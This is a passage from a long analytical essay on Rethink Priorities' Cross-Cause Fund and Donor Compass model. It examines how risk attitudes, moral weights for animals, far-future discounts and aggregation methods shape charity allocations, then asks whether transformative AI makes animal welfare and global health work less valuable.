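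In the version launched in May, the model then summarised each fund's effects in a grid of six time periods by eight attitudes to risk. The periods run from the first five years to everything more than 500 years away. Thousands or more simulations of a fund's work produce a spread of possible outcomes, and the attitude to risk determines how the model turns that spread into one number. A risk-neutral attitude takes the plain average. A "downside critical" attitude multiplies harms by five before averaging. An "upside skeptical" attitude counts outcomes fully up to the 97.5th percentile and then reduces their weight according to

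weight = e^(−(ln 100 / 1.5) × (p − 97.5))

where p is the outcome's percentile. The weight falls to 1% at the 99th percentile, and the model sets it to zero from the 99.9th.

Moral weights and time discounts come in only at this point. A moral weight is the value of a benefit for one kind of being relative to the same benefit for another, and a time discount is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a worldview cares about effects in a given period. For one kind of effect, the score is

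moral weight × sum over periods of (effect in the period × discount for the period)

and a fund's score is the total for all its effects. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives an example. Per $1 million, GiveWell's fund saves 11,706 years of life in the first five years, 910 in the next five, 325 in the ten after that and 65 by year 100. With discounts of 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70, and a moral weight of 1, this comes to about 12,900. Less disability and higher incomes bring the total to about 20,000.

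The Cross-Cause Fund launched with 14 worldviews. Five of them, with a combined credence of 30%, gave no weight to anything more than 100 years away. A reader who checked the published inputs reported that consequentialist worldviews, which judge actions by their results, had 60% of the credence.

Rethink Priorities has since replaced the method's time discounts with two factors for each period. One allows for effects fading over time, and the other for "cluelessness", the possibility that any guess about whether distant effects are good or bad is arbitrary. The revised method also adjusts each fund separately for the effects of advanced AI. For animals, it separates the probability that a creature matters at all from how much it matters if it does. A donor who dislikes gambles may want to treat a chicken with a 50% chance of feeling pain differently from one that certainly feels half as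 much as a human, because helping the first might achieve nothing.

### An invented example

Suppose that another $1 million would achieve the following:

- **Nets:** 10,000 years of human life, all within 20 years
- **Hen campaign:** 1 million years of hen suffering averted, all within 20 years
- **AI safety grant:** 1,000 expected years of human life within a century, and 100 million more than 500 years away

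Two worldviews are risk-neutral and count a year of human life as 1. The near-term worldview counts a year of hen suffering as 0.02 and gives no weight to effects more than 500 years away. The long-term worldview counts a year of hen suffering as 0.005 and gives those effects a weight of 0.001.

| Project | Near-term score | Long-term score |
|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Hen campaign | **20,000** | 5,000 |
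| AI safety grant | 1,000 | **101,000** |

With the lower hen weight, 0.005, the campaign's score under the near-term worldview would fall to 5,000 and nets would come first. The ranking switches at a weight of 0.01, so a donor choosing between the two only needs to judge whether a hen matters more than a hundredth as much as a person. A donor may be able to do that without knowing exactly how much a hen matters.

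Changing the weight given to the far future can also reorder the three projects, even though the projects themselves stay the same. If distant effects had a weight of just 0.0002 in the near-term worldview, the AI grant would score 21,000 and come first. If their weight in the long-term worldview fell from 0.001 to zero, the grant would drop from first place to last.

### How should the worldviews share the money?

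Suppose the donor has $10 million, gives the near-term worldview a credence of 80% and the long-term one 20%, and can ignore diminishing returns. One option is to split the money in proportion to credence and spend each share on the project that scores highest under that worldview, so the hen campaign gets $8 million and the AI grant gets $2 million.

Another option is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means averaging each project's scores across the worldviews, weighted by credence, and funding the project with the highest average:

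- Nets: 10,000
- Hen campaign: 0.8 × 20,000 + 0.2 × 5,000 = 17,000
- AI safety grant: 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 101,000 = 21,000

The AI grant now gets all $10 million, though it comes last by a wide margin under the worldview the donor finds four times as plausible as the long-term one. A credence of only about 17% in the long-term worldview is enough to send the whole budget to the grant. If the grant saved a thousand times as many distant lives, a credence of 0.02% would be enough.

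Supporters of this method can reply that if a grant has a one in five chance of doing enormous good, it seems strange to ignore how enormous that good is. But the method's result also depends on the choice of unit. If the donor gives the long-term worldview a credence of 10% and measures everything in years of human life, the hen campaign wins by 18,500 to 11,000. The donor could instead measure everything in years of hen suffering, without changing how either worldview compares hens with people. One year of hen suffering then counts as 1 in both worldviews, while a year of human life counts as 50 in the near-term worldview and 200 in the long-term one. The hen campaign now averages 1 million and the AI grant about 2.07 million, so the grant wins.

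At launch, the real model gave a year of human life a weight of 1 in every worldview, while the revised version gives that weight to a year lived with disability. If the worldviews disagree about how those two compare, the change of unit alone could alter what this method recommends.

Nash bargaining avoids the problem by treating the worldviews as parties to a negotiation and picking the split that maximises the product of their gains, each raised to the power of the credence in that worldview. Multiplying all of one worldview's scores by a constant doesn't change the split. With credences of 80% and 20%, and no gain for either worldview if they fail to agree, the hen campaign gets about $8.3 million and the AI grant $1.7 million. Making the distant benefits a thousand times larger moves the split only to about $7.9 million and $2.1 million. That stability is attractive only if one distrusts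 the huge estimate of those benefits.

*There is no such thing as expected moral choice-worthiness* (2023) proves that this average is undefined under very minimal definitions of a moral theory, and that every theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty has some pathological consequences. Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* also stresses that the methods disagree profoundly even when given the same beliefs and facts.

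The Cross-Cause Fund therefore uses several methods, nine at launch and six now. Each one allocates the whole budget, and the final allocation is their average, weighted by the team's confidence in each. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* says it favours bargaining methods because they prevent one extreme view from determining the whole allocation. Averaging is a sensible compromise, but it isn't neutral, because it applies the first of the two approaches above to the methods themselves, dividing money among them in proportion to credence.

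### What happens after 500 years?

In the real model, the distant numbers are far larger than in the invented example. The walkthrough scores the funds under a risk-neutral worldview that values only effects on humans and gives effects more than 500 years away a weight of 0.10. Sentinel Bio scores about 1.1 × 10^31, and GiveWell's fund scores about 20,000. Almost all of Sentinel Bio's score comes from those distant effects, and they would outweigh GiveWell's total unless their weight fell to about 2 × 10^−28. For practical purposes, any weight above zero therefore gives the same ranking.

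The scores are so large because the model mostly assumes a "time of perils", in which humanity faces an unusually high risk of extinction now and a much lower risk later if it survives. If the risk stayed at 0.1% a year forever, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 years. If the risk fell to one in a million a year, humanity could expect to last about a million years, so preventing extinction today would be worth roughly a thousand times more.

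A reader, Clara Torres Latorre, asked in the comments on Rethink Priorities' announcement whether any non-zero weight on the last period would swamp the rest. Duffy confirmed that the results can be sensitive to that weight, but said the fund doesn't rely on one worldview. Some of the 14 worldviews give the far future no weight, which leaves room for moral weights and other assumptions to affect the allocation. Duffy also acknowledged that risk might never fall as the model assumes, and suggested discounting distant estimates year by year, since a guess about the year one million deserves less trust than one about the year 501.

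The revised factors for fading and cluelessness make the reasons for a discount clearer, but they still apply one number to everything after 500 years. Setting that number to 0.01 leaves Sentinel Bio ahead by more than 25 orders of magnitude. The far future still doesn't determine the whole budget, because some worldviews give it zero weight and most of the aggregation methods don't give large scores extra influence.

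The attitude to risk matters just as much. When the walkthrough switches from risk-neutral to upside skeptical, GiveWell's score barely changes, from 20,024 to 19,796, but Sentinel Bio's falls from 1.1 × 10^31 to −5.2 × 10^29. The score turns negative because the fund's work raises the risk of extinction in some simulations, and upside skepticism removes the best outcomes but keeps the worst. Someone who distrusts estimates of 10^31 lives saved has equal reason to distrust estimates of 10^31 lives lost, so upside skepticism seems narrower than a general caution about extreme numbers. Michael St Jules, another commenter, described an alternative that discounts both extremes.

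The walkthrough uses credences of 80% for the upside-skeptical worldview and 20% for the risk-neutral one. Splitting $10 million in proportion to these credences gives $8 million to GiveWell and $2 million to Sentinel Bio. Maximising expected choiceworthiness gives all $10 million to Sentinel Bio, and with the published scores it would do so for any risk-neutral credence above about 4.4%.

*Refusing to Quantify is Refusing to Think (about trade-offs)* argues that people wrongly regard global health as the choice that avoids extreme assumptions, when very high-impact prospects will outweigh it unless the donor gives them near-zero credence. This is correct if the donor averages scores across worldviews, but not necessarily if the donor divides the money between worldviews or bargains among them. A reply in the essay's discussion also rejects its starting point, arguing that if estimates of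 the total effect on welfare are hopelessly arbitrary, they may give no reason to act either way, and the donor can turn to other moral views.

### How much does a shrimp count?

Donor Compass's quiz begins by asking how much animals should matter. The answer that only humans matter sets every animal's weight to zero. The next answer, that animals matter "but much less than humans", gives a shrimp 0.1% of a human's weight. Commenting on Rethink Priorities' announcement, Grilo objected that this leaves out a large range of reasonable views. A weight of exactly zero requires certainty that no animal is sentient, while 0.1% is high enough to favour some animal projects over human ones.

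Grilo suggested basing weights on the number of neurons. A shrimp has about a millionth as many as a human. If weight rises in proportion to neurons, a shrimp's weight is 0.0001%, a thousand times lower than the quiz's lowest non-zero option. Grilo would let users raise the neuron ratio to any power from 0 to 2:

| Power | Shrimp's weight relative to a human |
|---|---|
| 0.188 | about 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
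| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 0.0000000001% |

The power of 0.188 roughly reproduces the estimates in a book by Bob Fischer that came out of Rethink Priorities' earlier Moral Weight Project. That project compared species by their capacity for welfare, meaning how good or bad their lives can be. Nobody knows which power is right, or whether neurons are the right thing to count.

Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, agreed that more low options could be valuable, but said that the quiz is a simplification shaped by feedback from early testers and that people with detailed views about animals should use the advanced mode. Grilo answered that the default options should also cover the range of reasonable disagreement. Grilo's argument is stronger. A person who thinks shrimp matter very slightly won't know that the quiz has rounded their view up a thousandfold, and adding one more answer would fix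 this. The omission affects only the quiz, because the fund's own allocation uses separate inputs, but that allocation is also sensitive to the weights given to invertebrates. Rethink Priorities itself warns that small changes in those weights can shift a lot of money, because there are so many invertebrates.

### Where the money goes

Readers discussing the May 2026 split put animal welfare at 46% of the total, including 13% for the EA Animal Welfare Fund. In August, a reader objected that animals were getting 2.5 times as much as global health, and AI risk twice as much as global health, or about a third of the fund. Together these figures imply roughly the following:

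| Cause | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 46% |
| Catastrophic risks | 36% |
| Global health | 18% |

The shares add up only if "AI risk" covers all three catastrophic-risk funds, so the reader probably counted nuclear weapons and biosecurity as AI. According to the fund's homepage, *Cross-Cause Fund*, Rethink Priorities is less confident in the division among those three than in the rest, because it depends on how likely AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons each are to cause extinction. The split also changes as the team revises the model.

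Rethink Priorities attributes the large share for animals to their numbers, the low cost of helping each one, and effects that are easier to observe than a reduction in extinction risk. Animals do not get everything because work on catastrophic risks does better under worldviews that value the long-term future, animals count for little under some worldviews, and animal funds run out of excellent opportunities sooner than global health funds do.

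### Is a model full of guesses better than judgement?

Davis argues that everyone who chooses between causes uses a model, even if they think they don't. Writing down the assumptions lets other people dispute them and lets the donor see what different assumptions would imply.

The hen estimate is a small example of how publishing a numerical estimate lets people find mistakes they couldn't find in an intuition. Grilo asked how the published range had been derived, and Duffy checked it, found that the upper end had been mistyped as 22 instead of 29, and corrected it.

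But explicit numbers don't remove judgement. Nick Laing, another reader, worried that the researchers' backgrounds leaned towards animals and catastrophic risks, and that this could affect the results of even an excellent project, since it involved perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions. Davis replied that Laing had misidentified the main contributors, that the project's leader had started out in global health, and that critics should point to specific inputs they think are wrong. That last request is fair when an input is visible and easy to interpret, such as the weight given to a chicken, but it is less useful when the concern is what the researchers decided to leave out.

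Grilo found one such decision, which was to leave out effects on soil animals. Cage-free farming changes how much feed hens need, and therefore how much land farmers use, which affects enormous numbers of ants and termites in the soil. Grilo thinks these effects could be much larger than the effects on hens, and doesn't know whether they are good or bad. Duffy replied that the model excludes indirect effects for now because the team has no framework for treating them evenly across all funds. Grilo then asked why effects on soil animals were too uncertain to include when effects 500 years away were not. Duffy answered that researchers have established ways of modelling extinction risk and broadly agree that preventing extinction is good, but have no such methods or agreement for soil animals. Laing would have left out both soil animals and effects 500 years away. Duffy's distinction is reasonable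 for a first version, though it means the allocation partly reflects which speculative effects academics happen to have studied.

The highest explicit estimates are also usually partly due to luck. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* argues that this should be extremely worrying when the uncertainty is poorly understood, because the usual statistical correction requires precise probabilities that nobody has. The upside-skeptical attitude is a rough defence against this problem, but its 97.5% threshold is a guess, and Rethink Priorities acknowledges that a different threshold would have given different results.

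A $1 million model that guides $200 million of spending has to improve that spending by 0.5% to pay for itself. Rethink Priorities suggests that when hundreds of millions of dollars are at stake, an improvement of even 0.001% could justify a million-dollar investment in modelling. That is wrong, because 0.001% of $200 million is only $2,000. A 0.5% improvement is still a low bar if causes differ as much as the worldviews imply, but only if the model influences all $200 million.

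A model like this is most useful for finding out which assumptions most affect the answer. The walkthrough shows that attitudes to risk and the far future matter more than any plausible error in GiveWell's estimates, which someone relying on intuition could easily miss. The model is much weaker evidence that animals should get 46% instead of 30%. Rethink Priorities accepts that many nearby splits are probably just as defensible. At launch it promised a detailed sensitivity analysis, which is still listed as in preparation in its FAQ. Until that appears, donors can do some of the analysis themselves by changing one input at a time in Donor Compass.

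### Does uncertainty favour spreading the money?

In Rethink Priorities' own walkthrough, a $10 million budget goes entirely to Sentinel Bio under the risk-neutral worldview and entirely to GiveWell under the upside-skeptical one. Risk aversion changes which recipient gets the money, and the money is spread only when the model divides the budget between the two worldviews. Rethink Priorities says that even a little risk aversion, or some cluelessness about the far future, makes a diversified portfolio more rational than putting everything into AI, but the walkthrough doesn't support this for a single worldview.

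Uncertainty about facts doesn't justify splitting a donation either. If a donor's best estimate is that a hen-welfare campaign produces 17 units of benefit per dollar and malaria nets produce 10, each dollar moved to nets loses 7 expected units, however uncertain both estimates are. Coefficient Giving spreads its grants across several worldviews, but accepts that there is a case for backing only the best one if a funder wants to maximise expected impact. Its reasons for spreading grants apply when several worldviews are highly plausible and putting everything into one would make returns fall steeply. Unlike a foundation with billions of dollars, a donor with $5,000 gives too little to cause that fall.

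That leaves the donor with two possible reasons to split the money. They might want to be fairly sure of having done some good, which is understandable but partly concerns their own record. Or they might think that each worldview they take seriously deserves a share, as under proportional division or bargaining, in which case they could reasonably give $4,000 to hens and $1,000 to AI safety. A donor who prefers to average the scores should give everything to one project, and should expect the choice of project to depend heavily on the largest and least certain number in the comparison.

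The same difficulty affects the Cross-Cause Fund. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round distributed more than $700,000. This is less than one of the model's $2 million steps, yet the fund divided it according to the plan for $200 million. Rethink Priorities justifies this by treating each gift as part of a "megadonor" large enough to fill up the best opportunities. That makes sense if other donors will bring the total close to $200 million and follow the same plan. If they won't, diminishing returns give almost no reason to divide $700,000 eight ways, and the money should go wherever the model would send its first $2 million.

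## Does the coming of advanced AI make work on other problems pointless?

The estimates so far have mostly assumed that a hen campaign or a malaria charity will keep achieving roughly what it does today. Many people who expect transformative AI soon doubt this. They ask why anyone should spend ten years campaigning against cages if AI will end factory farming, or kill everyone, before the campaign finishes.

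This question combines two claims. One is that AI undercuts other projects by making their results worthless or nearly so. The other is that AI work outweighs other projects, which keep their value but do less good per dollar. Suppose a dollar does 20 units of good in a hen campaign, 10 in bed nets and 15 in an AI safety team. If AI will wipe out nine-tenths of the campaign's results, a dollar to the campaign does only 2 units of good, and the AI team comes first. If a dollar to the AI team actually does 150 units, the team also comes first, but a dollar to the campaign still does 20.

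A donor who can fund anything would fund the AI team whether AI undercuts the hen campaign or AI work merely outweighs it. A donor who can't or won't fund AI work should switch to nets in the first case and stay with hens in the second. The two claims also need different evidence. Undercutting depends on what AI will do to farming or malaria, while outweighing depends on what an AI safety team can do with another dollar.

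Hayley Clatterbuck and other members of Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigations Team examined the undercutting claim in 2025, after hearing it from funders and people who had begun to doubt their own projects. They divided it into three arguments.

### Will aligned AI solve the problem anyway?

The optimistic argument goes like this:

1. AI far more capable than people will arrive soon, and it will be aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals people want it to.
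2. This AI will end malaria, factory farming and similar problems, whatever people do now.
3. Work that only achieves what AI would soon have achieved anyway is worthless.
4. So work on these problems is worthless now.

Whether AI makes work on another problem pointless depends on how soon it solves that problem. A cure for malaria in 2032 would not help a child who dies of it in 2027. One reader of the team's analysis pointed out that bed nets last only about three years, so AI reduces their value only if it ends malaria within roughly that time. Forecasting that is much bolder than forecasting human-level AI within three years, because the AI would still have to find a solution and people would have to deliver it.

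Someone has to invent a solution, make it practical and reliable, and get it into use. A lack of hardware, energy, data or legal permission can stall any of these steps, but the team expects the most trouble with delivery. Excellent HIV drugs already exist, for example, but political changes in the United States removed money and infrastructure that got them to patients. The team cites an estimate that political failure of this kind will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030.

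It therefore suggests asking whether each project needs only a discovery to succeed or also changes in law, culture and prices, whether AI can help with each of those, and whether opponents will be using AI too. Meat companies will certainly use AI to make factory farming more profitable, while work against malaria faces no such opposing industry. By this test, AI is much more likely to make work on a malaria drug redundant than work on changing farming law.

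Research is the kind of work most at risk of becoming pointless as AI advances. The team argues that AI may still need people to collect some data, such as how many farmed chickens have foot sores, and that ethical limits on human experiments will slow AI as they slow human researchers. But it accepts that AI could take over much of this work in the longer term. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* offers another reason to continue: unfinished human work can direct the AI that takes it over. Its example is theoretical research on AI alignment, where even stating the problem well is hard. This reason applies better to moral philosophy than to a survey of foot sores, which AI could simply repeat.

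The team also replies that if aligned AI will solve everything, it will solve AI safety too, so AI work is equally pointless. This is right about AI projects whose results a later system could easily reproduce, but wrong about work that helps determine whether the system is aligned at all, because the optimistic argument assumes an alignment that people still have to achieve.

### Will misaligned AI make everything else irrelevant?

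The pessimistic argument is shorter:

1. On the present course, superintelligent AI will kill everyone.
2. If everyone dies, nothing that other projects have achieved will matter.
3. So the only worthwhile work is preventing this.

Nuclear war would also make most other work irrelevant, yet hardly anyone thinks all other work should stop until the risk is gone. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons and 1 in 10 from AI. He has since adjusted these estimates slightly. With a 1 in 10 risk, other projects keep nine-tenths of their expected later value, plus everything they achieve before a catastrophe, such as keeping a hen out of a cage in 2027.

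This argument makes other work nearly worthless only if the catastrophe is both nearly certain and close. Some people believe it is. For everyone else, a 1 in 10 chance of losing everything is a powerful reason to work on AI because that work may outweigh other work, not because other work is nearly worthless.

Some of the worst outcomes of advanced AI would leave people and animals alive, perhaps under a permanent dictatorship or with far more factory farming than today. Work that makes those outcomes less likely becomes more valuable as the danger from AI grows.

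The optimistic and pessimistic arguments are often combined into a dilemma. If AI goes well, it will solve the other problems, and if it goes badly, nobody will be around to have them. The team objects that this treats the arrival of AI as one event with two possible results, when it may be many changes spread over years that affect some places long before others. It notes that Bertrand Russell predicted in 1951 that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end in human extinction, a collapse into barbarism or a single world government. None of these happened, and conventional armies and ordinary diplomacy continued to matter. One failed prediction about a weapon is weak evidence about a technology that can do research, but it is a good reason not to assume that only extreme outcomes are possible.

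### Should everyone wait until the dust settles?

The last argument needs no view about whether AI will turn out well or badly:

1. AI will unpredictably change costs, politics, people's values and which problems are most urgent.
2. Plans that suit today's world will probably fit the new one badly.
3. Money and people held in reserve can follow better plans later.
4. So it is better to save, build up resources and wait.

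The team answers that people nearly always know more later, so this reasoning could justify waiting forever. A field that stops work also loses its experts, leaving nobody to advise when the changes come. Some knowledge should remain useful after the upheaval, such as which animals can suffer and what makes them suffer. AI safety research could also become outdated, because AI systems and the laws around them may soon be very different from those researchers study today.

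One of the team's replies is weaker. They suggest that if nobody knows whether AI will help or hinder a project, the possibilities may cancel out and leave the current plan as the best bet. But people design good plans around present conditions, so a large change is more likely to harm a plan than improve it. For example, a transformation of the food industry could easily undermine a campaign aimed at the buying policies of today's supermarkets.

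*TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* argues that the farmed animal movement should mostly invest now and spend later. It estimates a chance of over 20% that transformative AI will produce a technical plan for making meat without animals within about 15 years. Such a plan would not end factory farming, but it might make later work against it 2 to 10 times as cost-effective. At exactly 20%, the expected gain from waiting is a factor of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 at the low end and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 at the high end. If the movement lost 2% of its effectiveness each year while it waited, it would have about 74% left after 15 years, which would turn the 1.2 into a loss and cut the 2.8 to about 2.1. The case for waiting therefore depends on the higher multiplier or on a considerably higher chance of the breakthrough.

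It is also an odd argument for calling farm animal work pointless, because it predicts the work will become more valuable. Some of its proposals are for work to do now, such as making sure the new meat can get halal certification at scale.

### Could AI end factory farming?

Factory farming is the usual test case because the proposed solution is specific: AI would make cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, so cheap that nobody would bother to raise animals.

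Rethink Priorities' *AI and Cultivated Meat* (2026) reviews the AI tools available in April 2026 and judges which obstacles they could help with over the next five years.

| What cultivated meat needs | Could AI help within five years? |
|---|---|
| Better cells and nutrient liquids | Yes |
| Cells that survive in much larger tanks | Yes |
| The taste and texture of ordinary meat | Yes |
| Profitable production | Partly |
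| Faster approval by regulators | Partly |
| Cheaper plants and equipment | Unclear, leaning no |
| More investment | Unclear, leaning no |
| Willing consumers | Unclear |
| An end to political bans | Leaning no |

A cultivated meat company that can afford only 100 of 1,000 possible experiments on nutrient liquids, for instance, can use AI to pick the most informative 100. These tools are limited mainly by a lack of data, which companies keep secret. Conventional meat producers can also use AI, and they have more data and money, so Rethink Priorities can't tell whether AI will help cultivated meat replace conventional meat.

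These judgements assume that transformative AI does not arrive within the five years, but the undercutting argument is about what happens when it does. *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI* considers systems that match skilled human experts across most fields and might generate the missing data themselves. It lists seven conditions for cultivated meat to succeed: someone has to point the AI at the problem, the science has to work, manufacturing has to scale up affordably, regulators have to speed up or get out of the way, governments have to lift bans, consumers have to choose the product, and all of this has to happen quickly enough to help animals.

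A long list like this is useful for finding what could go wrong, but multiplying the probabilities of its conditions would exaggerate the difficulty. If the first six conditions each had an 80% chance and were independent, all six would hold only about 26% of the time. But they aren't independent. A reader objected that the outcomes may be correlated, and that a failed attempt isn't final, because governments can later repeal bans. Cheap, tasty meat would itself put pressure on regulators to approve it and on governments to lift bans.

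Clatterbuck's team had said that even with a cheap method, building enough plants would probably take years. A reader answered that it might take only a couple of years, because AI could go straight to an efficient process and speed up construction, investors made rich by AI would have the money, and firms could build many plants at once. Clatterbuck agreed that capacity was not a significant bottleneck and called the argument "a really weak plank" in the team's case. She now rests the case on social and legal barriers, which might keep people from switching and so discourage anyone from building the plants.

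The concession removes the team's most concrete source of delay. The meat industry can also change quickly. *Incumbents Might Be Replaced During AI Takeoff, Including in Animal Agriculture* notes that the same companies have tended to stay dominant, but a reader replied that the move from small farms to factory farms was one of the fastest disruptions imaginable.

**Would people switch to cultivated meat?** The blogger Bentham's Bulldog suggested an 80% chance that advanced AI leads to cultivated meat and a 70% chance that cultivated meat then displaces factory farms, or 56% overall. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* accepts the 80% but puts the chance of displacement at 40%, or 32% overall. Both estimates are openly guesses, and the lower one assumes that humans as we know them still exist.

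One argument for the lower guess is that the robots and cheap materials that would make cultivated meat affordable would also make animal meat cheaper. If a year's supply cost a rich population $10 from animals and $10.25 from tanks, the price difference would hardly matter and people would buy what they preferred. Only 13% of consumers would currently prefer cultivated meat. Cultivated beef may well become cheaper than farmed beef, because a cow turns so much of its feed into things nobody eats. But shrimp need less than two kilos of feed per kilo of growth, so cultivated shrimp may never be cheaper than farmed shrimp.

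Readers of both essays thought this underrated the product. They doubted that shoppers would be squeamish about cultivated meat if it looked and tasted the same as conventional meat. Producers might also prefer a method without bird flu or slaughterhouses. Preferences measured before a product is widely available are weak evidence about what people will buy in a much richer world. But seven American states, Italy and Hungary already ban cultivated meat, and one reader calculated that a few more countries could bring about a ban across the European Union. Another replied that governments could not protect a more expensive and dirtier industry for decades. Both could be right, and a ten-year ban would still affect a great many animals.

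Clatterbuck herself raised the possibility that huge capacity would come before public acceptance and make the alternatives so cheap that attitudes change quickly, though she was quite uncertain about this.

AI could make things worse for animals. An AI that faithfully serves what most people want today would help them produce more cheap meat. Tucker-Davis argues that this has begun, pointing to 26-storey pig farms in China that run on AI. In an interview described in *AI does not absolve us of helping animals*, Lewis Bollard warned that better technology could make farming ever more intensive. Pessimists in *What could AI mean for animals?* imagine factory farms spread across the galaxy.

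Wealth could also make farms much more humane without anyone giving up meat. If decent treatment cost almost nothing relative to incomes, laws might require it or shoppers might demand it. Clatterbuck thought richer people would probably buy higher-welfare meat, but was less confident that they would choose meat grown in tanks.

### What if the future is too strange for any of this?

All these forecasts assume that shoppers, supermarkets and regulators will still exist. Dickens (2026), in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, argues that there is no plausible future in which AI is transformative and society stays recognisable. On this view, either AI progress slows, because it hits a limit or people stop it, or superintelligence makes the world radically weird. A critic of the seven conditions similarly argued that once cheap copies of an AI can outperform nearly every worker, unemployment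 approaches 100%, and that assuming food regulators will carry on as before is itself a bold prediction. The reply was that institutions and tastes may change more slowly than that, at least for a while, because people may insist that humans make the final decisions or may want the food they know.

Some AI safety people go further and expect biological humans to disappear or become marginal even if things go well, which would leave hardly anyone eating meat. One reader compared the remaining humans to the Amish. Matt Reardon, who defends the view that factory farming will end, argues that a civilisation able to settle space would have far better uses for matter and energy than raising animals on distant planets. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* asks whose values decide what counts as a better use. People today feed animals soybeans they could eat themselves, and they don't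 consider this a mistake.

This is the best objection to the team's case, because it removes the bottlenecks on which the case relies. But it doesn't establish that animal work is worthless. If AI progress slows, Dickens's argument gives no reason to discount a hen campaign, and if it doesn't slow, the argument gives little basis for predicting what happens to animals. A moderate belief that AI will end factory farming isn't enough to make the campaign worthless either. A 32% chance would leave 68% of the cases in which the campaign's later results could matter, and a 56% chance would leave 44%. Only something like the 99% certainty that one reader attributes to Reardon would leave almost none, and even then the hens that leave their cages before the change would benefit.

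### Does undercutting matter if AI work is worth more anyway?

In *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, Shah, a research scientist on DeepMind's AGI safety team, says the most important reason to put AI first is that AI is a big deal, so work that makes it go better is worth more than other work. He agrees that much other work looks about as valuable as before. But if AI work nearly always outweighs it, the team's argument that AI doesn't undercut other work makes no difference to what anyone should choose.

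Clatterbuck accepted that the question would be unimportant if AI never undercut other projects but always outweighed them, though she doubted that this was generally true. Her team deliberately left out the larger comparison between AI work and everything else. That is a reasonable limit for one piece of research, but anyone who concludes from the team's replies that they can carry on as before has skipped Shah's question. Finding out whether AI work outweighs the best alternatives requires a separate comparison of what each would achieve with more money.

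Another reader suggested a more moderate version of undercutting, in which AI might cut the expected value of other work by 50% to 90%, which would still justify moving a lot of money. This is right up to a point. A 50% cut would put an AI project ahead of any project that had been less than twice as valuable, and a 90% cut would put it ahead of any that had been less than ten times as valuable. But the AI project's value has to be discounted too. If the same upheaval would waste half of it, a 90% cut to the other project would put the AI project ahead only if the other had been less than five times as valuable.

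Clatterbuck agreed that the chance of AI solving a problem can substantially reduce a project's value, but rejected applying a single discount to all projects, because AI can also make a problem worse or more important to solve. If a new farming technology would let AI intensify factory farms, a campaign to outlaw that technology becomes more valuable. Restricting the ingredients for biological weapons does only moderate good while few people know how to use them, and much more once AI can supply the knowledge.

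Shah was sceptical that many projects gain like this, and would assume that a project which looked great before considering AI won't look substantially better after considering it. That is a sensible default for projects people chose before thinking about AI. Clatterbuck's examples are mostly projects one would choose because of AI. They show that the discount shouldn't be the same for every project, but not that the average discount on existing work is small.

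The undercutting question matters most to people who will stay in their field whatever the answer to Shah's question. In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, Conrad (2026), a funder of alternatives to meat, gives at least a 50% chance that transformative AI, or something close to it, will arrive within one to six years. Conrad wants such funders to support work on whatever will hold their field back once research gets fast. For cultivated meat, that means regulation and policy more than laboratory work.

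A reader found it strange to believe in such short timelines and not reconsider switching to AI work. Conrad agreed that more grantmakers should consider switching but expected few to do so, because they know their own fields and experienced staff at an AI charity might make better AI grantmakers. Conrad also admitted that adapting one's existing work might still be denial on some level.

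## Which projects lose value and which gain if transformative AI comes soon?

Conrad expects most funders to stay in their own field, but they still have to choose among its projects, and transformative AI would affect some more than others. A machine that stuns shrimp before slaughter can spare them pain within a year or two, while a new academic field may take twenty years to help any animals. How much value a project loses depends on when its benefits arrive, how likely transformative AI is to arrive first, and how much of the benefit would remain afterward.

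### A model of timing

Suppose transformative AI has the same chance, h, of arriving in any given year. The chance that it still hasn't arrived by the end of year t is then (1 − h)^t. Let b_t be the good a project would do in year t if AI never came, and let r be the share of that good it would still do if AI had come by then. The project's expected value is the sum over all years of

b_t × [(1 − h)^t + r × (1 − (1 − h)^t)]

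Take two projects that would do equal amounts of good in a world without transformative AI. The fast one pays equal benefits in years 1 to 3, and the slow one pays equal benefits in years 8 to 17. They keep the following shares of their value:

| | Fast project | Slow project |
|---|---|---|
| h = 5%, r = 0 | 90% | 53% |
| h = 15%, r = 0 | 73% | 15% |
| h = 5%, r = 0.5 | 95% | 77% |
| h = 15%, r = 0.5 | 86% | 57% |

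If h is 15% and nothing survives (r = 0), the slow project must be about five times as good as the fast one to be worth choosing. If h is 5%, it must be only 1.7 times as good. Raising r from 0 to 0.5 helps the slow project slightly more than cutting h from 15% to 5%, so a donor who considers only timelines is ignoring a factor that can matter at least as much.

The share r is an average over very different futures, so a project whose results would survive intact in half of them and vanish in the rest has an r of 0.5. The share is also counterfactual, so if AI would have freed the hens anyway, a campaign that freed them earlier gets no credit for the years after AI arrives, even though the hens are still out of their cages.

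If r = 1, the arrival of AI doesn't change a project's value. If r is above 1, the project does more good after AI arrives than it would have without AI, and slow projects gain the most because more of their benefits come late. With r = 3 and h = 15%, the fast project is worth 1.5 times its original value and the slow one 2.7 times. r can also be negative, if a project's effects would become harmful after AI arrives.

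### Which yearly chance is right?

Published forecasts imply anything from about 5% a year to more than 30%, partly because they are forecasts of different events.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, sees a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after that. It would cover the whole range of human thought, including inventing new scientific theories.

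Ege Erdil, a researcher at the same company, forecasts something more drastic. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) gives Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040.

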